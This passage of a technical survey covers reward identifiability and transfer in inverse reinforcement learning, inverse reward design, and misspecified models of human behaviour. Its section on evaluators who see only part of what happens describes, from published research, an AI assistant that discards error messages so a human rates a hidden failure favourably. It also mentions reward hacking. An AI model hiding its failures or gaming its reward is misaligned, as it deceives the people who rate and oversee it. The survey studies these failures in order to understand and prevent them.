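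Fu and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by restricting the reward to a function of the current state, so it cannot depend on the action. Their algorithm, AIRL, learns this reward together with a separate shaping term that captures the effect of future values. They discard the shaping term before transferring the reward. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics meet a technical condition, the learned reward gives the right policy under all dynamics. In their experiments, rewards learned this way still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after large changes in dynamics, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

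The restriction has to be correct, though. In the example above, the true reward is given for action 1 itself. A reward that depends only on the state could explain the same choices by assigning 1 to x and 0 to y. After the swap, an agent following that reward would take action 2 to reach x and again lose 1 unit.

### Adding a second environment

The other way is to observe people with the same true reward under different dynamics. In the example, let a be the reward for action 1 minus the reward for action 2, and let b be the reward for x minus the reward for y. The demonstrator's choices in the original environment show that a + b = 1. Both the true reward (a = 1, b = 0) and the shaped reward (a = −2, b = 3) satisfy this equation. In the swapped environment, the choices show that a − b = 1, which rules out the shaped reward. The only solution to both equations is the true reward, a = 1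 and b = 0.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they are *value-distinguishing*, roughly meaning that no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, counts as shaping in both. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let Tₐ be an environment's table of probabilities of moving from one state to another. Put the matrix I − γ₁Tₐ for one environment beside I − γ₂Tₐ for the other, where I is the identity matrix, and stack these pairs for all the actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if its rank is 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the columns are linearly independent. The rank is one short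 of 2n because adding the same amount to every reward never changes the best policy.

The environments may differ in their dynamics, their discount factors or both. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed the test. Two versions of a grid world also passed as a pair. The agent's moves failed to go as intended 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other.

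Many realistic environments don't meet this condition. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward. Suppose rain comes and goes over Alice's garden. Whether she likes rain doesn't affect how she would drive, so her driving will never reveal her preference. Usually this is harmless, since a robot that can't control the rain doesn't need to know, but it would matter if the robot later got control of the sprinklers.

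Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, which covers only one particular new environment. The reward will work there if observing a demonstrator in that environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They tested this in a grid world with 400 states, where wind pushed the agent. The reward was never fully identifiable, but after four demonstrators with different wind patterns, more demonstrators did not narrow the set further, and the recovered reward gave the right policy under new wind patterns.

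Knowing which features the reward depends on helps identify it too. In an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest, productivity changes regardless of what the firm does, so observing two demonstrators was not enough to identify an unrestricted reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, they could recover all three weights exactly from the same two demonstrators.

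### How different the environments must be

All these results assume the observer knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. With a limited number of demonstrations, two environments can pass the rank test and still be nearly useless as a pair.

If the second environment sends each action to the wrong destination 1% of the time, instead of swapping the destinations, choices there imply that a + 0.98b = 1. This still rules out the shaped reward in principle, but the true reward predicts action 1 in 73.1% of choices and the shaped one in 71.9%. An observer would need roughly 5,500 choices before this gap reached two standard errors. On a graph of a against b, each environment's equation is a line, and the lines cross at the true reward. They cross at a right angle when the destinations are swapped but at about 0.6 degrees here, so a tiny error in either line moves the crossing point a long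 way.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the recovered reward is the negative of the true one. The demonstrator prefers one of two states to the other, but actions have no effect in one environment and hardly any in the second. The demonstrator therefore acts almost at random in both, which is also nearly optimal for someone with the opposite preference. The two environments pass the rank test, yet an agent that optimizes the recovered reward does badly in a third environment where actions matter.

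To measure how much two environments differ, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The spaces here contain all the shaping changes that each environment cannot detect. Two environments always share at least one such change, adding a constant, so the smallest angle is always zero and the second smallest, θ, is the one that matters. Suppose both demonstrators come within ε̂ of the best possible value under the recovered reward. Then under any dynamics, a policy trained on that reward comes within

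ε̂ / (c × sin²(θ/2))

of the best possible true value, where c depends on the problem. This bound is nearly 20,000 times weaker at 0.6 degrees than at 90. It also tends to be loose, because c can be extremely small when the demonstrator plans far ahead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. In a grid world where demonstrators faced winds from different directions, stronger winds gave larger angles, and the recovered rewards transferred better.

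A reward learned from one demonstrator is guaranteed to transfer only approximately, and only to dynamics close to the original ones. Part of the error bound grows with the *largest* principal angle between the old and new dynamics, and this part remains even with unlimited demonstrations.

A developer who already knows where the robot will work needs the reward to transfer only to that place. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study transfer from one source environment to one known target. They remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. In the example with two actions, assuming that x and y both give a reward of 0 would select the true reward, whereas assuming that y gives −3 would select the shaped one. Their theorems therefore address how accurately one can estimate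 the reward that the assumption selects, but not whether the assumption is right.

Hao and colleagues show that estimating the reward and planning with it in the target environment together, instead of one after the other, removes the direct effect of small mistakes in the source estimate. A test in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported this comparison. Errors from limited data in both environments remain, and the method needs source data that cover the situations the agent will encounter in the target.

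### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

A robotics laboratory can often change an object's weight or a floor's friction easily, while each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which of the available environments the demonstrator should use next. They assume a finite list of environments with the same states and actions but different dynamics, and a reward that is linear in known features. In each of n rounds, the learner picks an environment and sees m demonstrations there. It tries to minimise its *worst-case suboptimality*, the largest loss in true value from using its policy in any environment on the list.

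The method depends on measuring how much each environment reveals about the reward weights. Demonstrations in an environment are informative about a combination of weights only if a small change in that combination would noticeably alter the demonstrator's behaviour. Formally, the information is the matrix of second derivatives of the best achievable value with respect to the weights. An environment's *information gain* is the information it would add about a combination of weights divided by the information already collected about that combination, using whichever combination gives the largest ratio.

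As a simplified example, suppose the demonstrations so far have given 100 units of information about grass and 2 about lava. A map that would add 10 units about grass and none about lava has a gain of 10/100 = 0.1. A map that would add only 1 unit about lava has a gain of 1/2 = 0.5, so the learner should choose it.

This calculation depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, and an estimate from little data can be badly wrong. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

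1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through the environments in turn until it has enough information about every combination of weights that the list can reveal.
2. In the active phase, it estimates the reward from all the demonstrations so far, calculates each environment's information gain under that estimate, and requests demonstrations where the gain is largest. It then updates the estimate and repeats.

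Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the loss in any listed environment is at most its information gain multiplied by a bound on the squared estimation error. The environment with the largest gain therefore has the weakest guarantee, and demonstrations there strengthen it. As the active phase continues, the largest gain falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. With high probability, the worst-case suboptimality after n rounds is at most about

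d\* × d / (n × m)

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent combinations of weights that the list can reveal, and d\* is a related quantity that also accounts for randomness in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound.

The number of environments on the list does not appear in this bound. It affects only the length of the warm-up, which must take up no more than half the rounds for the result to hold. If the learner simply kept going through the list, a long list with only one informative environment would waste most of the demonstrations, and the corresponding bound grows with the length of the list. (The theorem also limits the number of demonstrations per round and assumes a demonstrator who follows the soft policy with a known β.)

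When the new environment's dynamics are not on the list, the bound has an extra term for combinations of weights that matter there but can't be inferred from any listed environment. For example, if the robot can't reach lava on any listed map, demonstrations on those maps can't be used to infer the weight of lava. More demonstrations don't reduce the bias from this term, but a better list of environments can.

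### The experiments on choosing dynamics

Villin and colleagues ran their tests with simulated demonstrators who fitted the model exactly and gave one demonstration per round. One set of tests used random environments with 20 states, five actions and a list of ten dynamics. When all ten revealed the same information, every method did about equally well. The table shows results for two more varied lists, one in which all the dynamics differed from one another to a similar degree and one in which some differed far more than others. Each figure is 100 times the worst-case suboptimality over 1,000 new dynamics after 100 demonstrations.

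| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase algorithm | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Going through the list in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing the dynamics helped most when they varied unevenly. In that case, the learner concentrated on those that were informative about many others and on the one least like the rest. In both columns, a reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than copying the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. In these tests, every state-action pair had its own weight, which leaves as much room for shaping as possible. A reward with a few meaningful features would probably transfer better.

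In the other set of tests, an agent had to reach one of three goals in a maze, with 100 mazes on the list. Active selection without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the list did with 100. Villin and colleagues report this fivefold saving, but their theorem does not cover the version that achieved it. The two-phase algorithm caught up with that version after about 60 demonstrations. Computing the proper length of the warm-up requires knowing the true reward, so the researchers set the warm-up to a third of the budget, which was evidently too long.

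The theorem doesn't fully explain the savings in the random environments either. Its bound is better than the bound for going through the list only if there are more environments than identifiable combinations of weights. The list had only ten environments, while by Cao and colleagues' count, a single environment with 20 states and five actions can reveal 80 combinations.

The learner often picked mazes that nobody could solve. If walls block every goal but leave open space, a demonstrator who follows the soft policy wanders at random. The wandering shows that all reachable cells are equally good, which is hard for the learner to establish when the demonstrator heads straight for a goal. A real person in an impossible maze might give up, and the learner would then have to interpret that.

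### Many tasks with one hidden reward

So far only the dynamics have changed, but a robot may also get a new job. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who gives an agent a series of tasks. The true reward for each task is the sum of two parts:

reward for task t = θ + Rₜ

The agent knows the task reward Rₜ, which might reward a car for parking successfully. The hidden part θ is the same in every task and covers general standards, such as not blocking the neighbours' cars. For each task, the agent proposes a policy. If that policy is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε, it counts as a *surprise*, and the person demonstrates the best policy. The aim is to limit the total number of surprises.

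If the agent can design its own tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In each state, it offers the person a choice between staying and moving to a reference state whose reward is always zero, and it adds a known bonus for staying. Suppose the hidden value of a lava cell is −0.6. With a bonus of 0.5 the person leaves, so the value must be at most −0.5. With a bonus of 0.75 she stays, so it must be at least −0.75. One task can test every state at once, because the demonstration covers them all. Each task halves the remaining range, so if every value lies between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

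More often, the agent cannot choose its tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues have it maintain an ellipsoid containing every value of θ still consistent with the evidence. The agent acts as if θ were at the centre. When it surprises the person, she demonstrates a policy that is better than the agent's under the true θ but not under the central one. The agent can therefore discard the half of the ellipsoid in which its own policy would have been better. It then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues from the new centre.

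The region shrinks with every surprise but can never lose the true θ or its near neighbours, so the surprises must eventually stop. If the reward has d features, their total number is at most

2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε)

For four features and a tolerance of 0.1 (on a scale where every weight lies between −1 and 1), this is 175, whether the agent faces a thousand tasks or a million. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of surprises under any algorithm grows at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε). When the person shows single trajectories instead of complete policies, the agent needs many more demonstrations, because it has to average out chance variation before it can safely discard anything.

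The bound holds even if an adversary picks the tasks, and the robot doesn't have to identify θ. If every task is alike, the robot may never learn how Alice feels about lava, but it won't need to. The bound's weakness is that it doesn't limit when the surprises will come or how bad each one will be. The first lava could appear in the ten-thousandth task. That is acceptable if Alice checks each plan before the robot carries it out, but not if she discovers the problem only when she sees the robot drive into the lava.

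### New dynamics, new tasks and new features

These results cover different kinds of change.

| What is new | Example | What the results guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The robot's wheels slip | Transfer to any dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different environments, or to similar dynamics if they come from one |
| Task | The robot has to fetch a parcel | A limit on the number of surprises, if the new part of the reward is known |
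| Layout of familiar terrain | Another garden with dirt and grass | The same limit on surprises, if the reward is linear in features |
| A known feature that never varied before | The first map with lava, for a robot that can detect it | The same limit on surprises, but nothing before the first surprise |
| A property outside the feature list | Lava, for a robot that cannot detect it | Nothing |

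The theorems about dynamics require every environment to have the same states and actions, so strictly speaking they do not apply to a garden of a different shape, which has different states. Amin and colleagues' version with features does apply, because it lets each state's features change from task to task, and its bound depends only on the number of features.

### What follows for inverse reward design

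None of these papers analyses inverse reward design (IRD), but their negative results also apply to it, because Alice's proxy is evidence only about how the behaviours possible in its training environment compare with each other.

This can cause trouble even without lava. On the map Alice had in mind, every route took eight moves, so her proxy is evidence about how much better dirt is than grass but not about how good dirt is by itself. Weights of 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass fit as well as −0.4 and −0.7, because the second pair lowers the score of every route by the same 3.5. Suppose another map offers a straight path over three cells of grass and a detour over nine cells of dirt. The first pair of weights scores the path at −0.6 and the detour at 0.9, so the robot should take the detour. The second pair scores them at −2.1 and −3.6, so the robot should take the path. The robot can't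 tell from the proxy which route Alice would prefer, because it doesn't know how much she minds a longer trip.

IRD partly protects against potential shaping. If Alice adds a shaping bonus to her proxy to help the robot learn, and the bonus doesn't change the robot's behaviour on the training map, it doesn't change the posterior. A robot that took her proxy literally would carry the bonus to the next environment, where it might do harm. Candidate rewards that depend only on terrain also cannot include a bonus for a particular action, which removes much of the freedom that Cao and colleagues describe.

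The remedy is to gather evidence from several environments, for instance by having Alice write a reward for each. The maps must differ in the choices they offer. Ten more maps on which every route takes eight moves would not show whether Alice cares about speed, but one map with a short route and a long one could. The method by He and Dragan for proposing environments already looks for such maps. The guarantee from Villin and colleagues does not automatically extend to this method, because their proof assumes that the person demonstrates behaviour rather than choosing among proxies.

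Until such evidence arrives, a posterior has an advantage over a single recovered reward, though it doesn't always lead to the right action. A robot might give equal probability to the true and shaped rewards from the first example. After the destinations change places, action 1 is worth 1 under the true reward and −2 under the shaped one, while action 2 is worth 0 and 3. The robot would wrongly choose action 2 whether it maximized the mean or the worst case. But it can detect that the two rewards favor different actions, and ask before it acts.

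## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

A robot can ask Alice about a disagreement between two rewards only if it still considers both plausible. That depends on its model of how she turns what she wants into proxies, drives and button presses. Every method so far takes such a model as given, usually the Boltzmann rule. People systematically break that rule, and watching them more closely does not reveal which model is right.

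### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both. A planner and reward function are *compatible* if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly the observed behaviour.

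Suppose Alice drives to the target every weekday, staying on the dirt from Monday to Thursday and cutting across the grass on Fridays. Most people would guess that she dislikes grass and gets careless at the end of the week. The table lists that explanation first, then four others that fit her behavior just as well.

| Planner | Reward | What a robot optimising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
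| Sensible, but careless on Fridays | Dislikes grass | Dirt every day |
| Fully rational | Dislikes grass, except on Fridays | Dirt until Thursday, grass on Friday |
| Fully anti-rational (always picks the worst action) | Likes grass, except on Fridays | Grass until Thursday, dirt on Friday |
| Indifferent (drives this way whatever the reward) | Zero for everything | Anything |
| Anti-rational, but careless on Fridays | Likes grass | Grass every day |

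The middle column could contain any reward function, because we can always define a planner that ignores its reward and outputs Alice's weekly routine. More observation would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than potential shaping, which an observer can often overcome by watching a rational person in sufficiently different environments.

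An earlier theorem about corrupted rewards also applies here. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The robot cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with Alice's behaviour.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Given any compatible pair of planner and reward, a short program can recover the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

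Short programs can also build the three middle rows of the table from the behaviour alone. For the rational planner, the reward is 1 for whatever Alice does in each situation and 0 for everything else. For the anti-rational planner, it is the same reward with a minus sign. The indifferent planner needs only a list of what she does, so all three pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The last row is the first row with two minus signs added, so we can't use simplicity to choose between those two either, even though their rewards favour opposite routes every day.

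The proof is limited because "about as simple" allows for a constant difference that depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest. The proof is also specific to Kolmogorov complexity, as Rohin Shah points out in an introductory note to the informal version Armstrong posted on the forum LessWrong. It does not clearly extend to the regularisation methods used in machine learning. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it would have to specify the strength of every bias in every circumstance. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

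One commenter on the post objected that common sense quickly eliminates the absurd pairs. For example, a man who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself is evidently not choosing the worst action. Armstrong replied that each such constraint removes some wrong rewards but leaves a great many others. Both accept that inference needs assumptions beyond the data, but they disagree about how many.

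Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a mistake. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has acted irrationally. The Boltzmann rule is also a normative assumption. It excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners from the start, and if the reward cannot depend on the day of the week, Alice's Friday choices count as mistakes under it.

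### Which wrong models still give usable rewards

The Boltzmann rule is certainly wrong in detail, so it matters which errors it can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer with unlimited demonstrations but the wrong model of the demonstrator. They judge the inferred reward by whether it has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, by whether it ranks *all* policies in the same order.

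| Model the observer assumes | Demonstrators for whom it still works | What the observer gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | Anyone who sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often | The best policies |
| Boltzmann rule | Anyone who follows the Boltzmann rule with a different β | The ranking of all policies |
| Soft policy, as in inverse Q-learning | Anyone who follows a soft policy but values randomness differently | The ranking of all policies |
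| Perfect optimality | Nobody else | Nothing guaranteed |

The first row covers many kinds of imperfect people, but not someone whose most frequent choice is a mistake. If Alice takes the grass most days because she has never noticed the dirt path, the observer will conclude that grass is best.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, except in trivial cases. Suppose Alice can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 five steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.18 now, so she should wait. If she is short-sighted and acts on a factor of 0.8, it is worth only 0.66 to her, and she usually takes the smaller reward. An observer who assumes 0.9 concludes that the later reward is less than 1.69, and a robot optimising the inferred reward would repeat her mistake. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers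 often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

They count an inferred reward as a failure even if it is only slightly off. They expect small errors in the discount factor to do little damage but do not prove it. (*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how much damage errors of different sizes do.) In the simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the Boltzmann rule for people with other biases made inference far worse, both in random environments and in a driving task. In many cases, though, knowing the kind of bias was enough. An observer who knew that the person was short-sighted, but not by how much, did much better than one who assumed the Boltzmann rule.

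### Small errors in the model

A nearly correct model of a person can still give a badly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that this can happen whenever actions are continuous, such as steering angles. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half of the largest error possible.

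An assumed model can describe a person's overall behaviour almost perfectly and still lead to the wrong inference from a particular action. Suppose the robot sees Alice steer at exactly 12.7 degrees. The real Alice follows the assumed model, except that if her reward weight is extremely low, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an angle within a tiny interval around 12.7. The interval is so narrow that this hardly changes her overall behaviour. But because she chose an angle inside it, the robot should infer that her weight is extremely low, and it cannot do so using the assumed model.

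No real person has a quirk located precisely at the actions somebody happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore add an assumption, *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that each observed action supports one region of reward weights, with the evidence falling off steadily on either side. Then

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the weights. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The assumption fails in some simple navigation problems, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

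They also bound D for particular biases, but these bounds can be too loose to use. For a person who acts on a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, with four actions and rewards of at most 2, the bound on D is 80, which would permit almost any behaviour. The inequality also covers only reward weights, not the true reward lost by acting on them, because some new environment can always magnify a small difference in the weights.

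Their experiments are more reassuring than the bounds. In three grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, they simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, misunderstood the dynamics or were still learning. Small errors in the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players and used it as the true human policy. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell, with no sudden jumps.

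This is evidence against expecting the worst case, but it comes from an easy problem. The only unknown part of the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the simulated human was a network trained on the pooled games of ten people.

### People who are still learning

The Boltzmann rule also assumes that a person doesn't change. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who improved with practice in a small grid world with 25 candidate rewards. An observer that assumed they didn't change gave the true reward hardly more than its starting probability of 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations misled it most. An observer that allowed for learning usually did well, even when it had the details of how they learned wrong.

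People who are still learning can even reveal preferences that experts don't. Suppose one button gives an apple and another a banana, but the outcomes are swapped half the time. An expert knows that the buttons make no difference, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she prefers. A beginner doesn't know this yet, so if she gets an apple and presses the same button again, she shows that she likes apples.

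*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that a person's average regret eventually vanishes. In general, an observer can then infer her favourite action in each state but not how she ranks the others. That ranking matters when the favourite is unavailable, as in the earlier choice between flights.

### People who see only part of what happens

Evaluators can also be wrong because they cannot see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the paper's example, an AI assistant installs software by typing commands, and a person judges the result from the output on the screen. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. When the person sees no error, either the assistant did nothing or it failed and hid the failure.

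Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untouched system is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user will not know to fix it. The person sees a clean screen and thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing happened, so she values the clean screen at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. With β = 1, she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 98% of the time. If she could see everything, she would prefer the hidden failure only 27% of the time.

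When the person comparing trajectories didn't see everything that happened, standard RLHF still assumes she did, so it learns a reward that favours hiding errors. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that reward more precise but doesn't correct it. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the robot has the wrong grounding function, because it treats her choice as one between two trajectories when she was choosing between two beliefs about what happened.

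Lang and colleagues define two failures. *Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy makes people overestimate its reward by more than the best policy would, as in the example. *Overjustification* occurs when a policy gives up true reward to correct people's underestimates. For instance, if the person took every clean screen as a sign of hidden failure, an assistant could earn a higher rating by filling the screen with unnecessary logs. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, any policy that is optimal under the reward RLHF learns, but not under the true reward, shows at least one of these failures.

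The obvious fix is to model the person's beliefs as well. If the system knows exactly what she would believe after each observation, her comparisons sometimes determine the value of every trajectory up to a constant. In other realistic cases, even with this knowledge, several value functions fit all her choices, and acting on the wrong one can lead to arbitrarily high regret. Small experiments showed that modelling her beliefs can improve performance, but how to find out what she believes remains largely unsolved.

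### Wrong assumptions about a reward designer

Inverse reward design (IRD) can suffer from all of these errors because its likelihood depends on β, the training environment, the set of candidate rewards and the designer's view of the robot's behaviour.

A wrong β does the most harm when there is little evidence. Suppose the robot considers two candidates equally likely. Under one, the dirt route is worth 2 more to Alice than the grass route, and under the other it is worth 2 less. Alice dislikes grass, but she is new to writing rewards and her real β is 0.25, so she writes the wrong proxy 38% of the time. This time she writes the wrong one, and the robot takes the grass route in training.

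| β the robot assumes | Errors it expects from her | Posterior that she likes grass | Chance that 20 posterior samples miss the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 98% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 38% | 62% | less than 0.01% |

A robot that assumes β = 2 is nearly certain of something false. Planning for the worst case offers little protection, because a sample of 20 candidates will probably not include the true one. The robot also has little reason to ask her, because it expects to learn almost nothing from her answer.

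More maps reduce the danger if her errors are independent. With five maps, she gets most of them wrong 28% of the time, and the robot is then at least 98% sure of the wrong answer. With 101 maps, she gets most of them wrong less than 1% of the time. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β does not harm the ranking of policies when data is unlimited. But a designer often supplies only one proxy.

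Systematic errors do not average out. One participant in Booth and colleagues' study scored how good each situation was and forgot that rewards accumulate. A designer could make that mistake on every map. If Alice makes the same error on five maps, a robot that assumes β = 2 will favour the wrong candidate by nearly 500 million to one. With β = 0.25, the odds are only 12 to one, but they still favour the wrong candidate and grow with every map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their error model was simple, and planned to study biased designers and run experiments with people.

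The robot may also be wrong about which environments Alice had in mind. In the earlier example, it assumed that she had considered a map with lava and became virtually certain that lava was harmless. A little doubt would have prevented this. If the robot had given a 10% chance to her having thought only of dirt and grass, the probability that lava is harmful would have fallen from 50% to about 10% instead of to almost zero, and worst-case planning could still have taken it into account. The opposite mistake would only make the robot more cautious. (*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) addresses the general problem of being wrong about a person's options.)

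A narrow posterior is also no sign that the true reward is among the candidates, as the simulations by Mindermann and colleagues showed.

Finally, Alice may watch only part of the robot's behaviour while she adjusts its reward. If she checks that it reaches the target but not which route it took, her proxy provides no evidence about how she values grass, even though the training map was full of it. The likelihood should then use the behaviour she believed she was getting rather than what the proxy produced.

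### Learning the model from labelled examples

One reply to these problems is to stop writing down a model of the person and learn the connection from data. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, start with a collection of tasks for which the true reward is known. For each task, they have some examples of behaviour, T, and a set of states labelled with their true rewards, R(S). They train two networks together. The first, f, condenses the behaviour into a short list of numbers that represents the task. The second, g, takes that list and any state S and predicts the reward there. Training chooses both networks to

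minimise E[(g(S, f(T)) − R(S))²].

When used, the system takes a person's behaviour on a new task as input, predicts rewards for that task's states, and trains a policy on those predictions. The procedure does not assume that the person is trying to maximise reward, so her behaviour could be something else, such as pointing.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann. The labels supply the normative assumptions, because someone has already decided the right reward for each training task.

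Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the method is *asymptotically Bayes-optimal*. As the training data grow, the predicted reward approaches the average of the true reward over all tasks that could have produced the observed behaviour, weighted by each task's probability. A policy optimal for the predicted reward then earns, on average, as much true reward as any policy based on the same behaviour could. The proof assumes that returns are bounded, rewards are continuous, the labelled states cover everywhere the agent might go, the networks can represent the right answer, and training finds the best possible fit.

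The guarantee also requires behaviour and rewards to follow the same distribution in use as in training. People can behave in strange ways that nobody understands, as long as they behave the same way in both. The guarantee no longer applies if users encounter lava that was never in the training tasks, or if the demonstrators were experts and the users are beginners.

The guarantee is also about an average. If Alice's driving is equally consistent with harmless and harmful lava, the system predicts a reward halfway between the two. As with planning with the posterior mean, the prediction does not show that the system was unsure.

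The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it somewhere. Programs generated all the behaviour. On the pick-and-place task, the system received only gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. The resulting policies scored 0.82, where 1 means the object ends up at the goal and 0 means it gets no closer. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three methods that imitate demonstrations scored zero or less.

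In harder examples, the arm circled a point offset from the goal. The table shows how the scores depended on the amount of training data.

| Training data | Reaching | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 320 tasks, 1,000 labelled states each | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Training on the true reward | 0.96 | 0.90 |

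Predictable errors did little harm. The system still inferred good rewards when the arm reached for the wrong place, as long as different goals led to different behaviour. It can therefore learn even from an anti-rational demonstrator, whose behaviour is perfectly informative if one knows how to interpret it. Random errors were more damaging because they destroy information about the goal. In a grid-world benchmark of biased demonstrators, the method recovered nearly all of the available reward from 5,000 labelled examples, and matched or beat an earlier method that first learns a planner and then inverts it.

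Most failures came from gaps in the labels. When a policy explored states unlike the labelled ones, it sometimes found states where the predicted reward was wrongly high, which is another case of reward hacking. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest labelling the states that policies visit, but they leave open how to get labels outside a simulator, where the true reward is unknown.

The same approach could work for IRD. Researchers could give designers known goals, record the proxy rewards they write, and train a network to predict the goal from the proxy and its training environment. Ratner and colleagues already collected data of this kind in studies where participants tried to reproduce the behaviour produced by a hidden true reward. But designers copying a route on a screen may make different mistakes from designers working out what they want, and if they do, the condition on distributions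 fails.

### Checks to run before trusting the inference

The simplest check is to estimate β instead of guessing it. Researchers can give designers a task with a known true reward and count how often they write the better of two proxies. If designers succeed 62 times out of 100 when the two proxies differ in value by 2, β is log(62/38) / 2, or about 0.25. Schwarzer and colleagues list several earlier studies that used known rewards to estimate β, or what people believed about the dynamics, from demonstrations. Designers should practise first, because Giles and Chan found that early demonstrations are the most misleading.

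A single value of the rationality parameter β may not suit every judgement. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between comparisons, so that comparisons likely to be unreliable count for less. This weakens the effect of a bias but does not reverse it, and it requires knowing which comparisons to doubt.

It also helps to repeat the inference with other values of β and other kinds of planner, such as a short-sighted designer or one who never thought of lava. If the robot's chosen route changes, the answer depends more on the model of Alice than on the evidence she gave, and the robot should ask her. Without a better estimate of β, a low value is the safer guess. In grid-world tests, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that slightly underestimating a demonstrator's rationality seemed to do less harm than overestimating it,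 though the effect also depended on the amount of data.

One way to detect a missing candidate is to check how probable Alice's cue was under the candidate that explains it best. In the off-switch example, that probability was one in 400. One cue this improbable may be chance, but several suggest that the true reward is not on the list.

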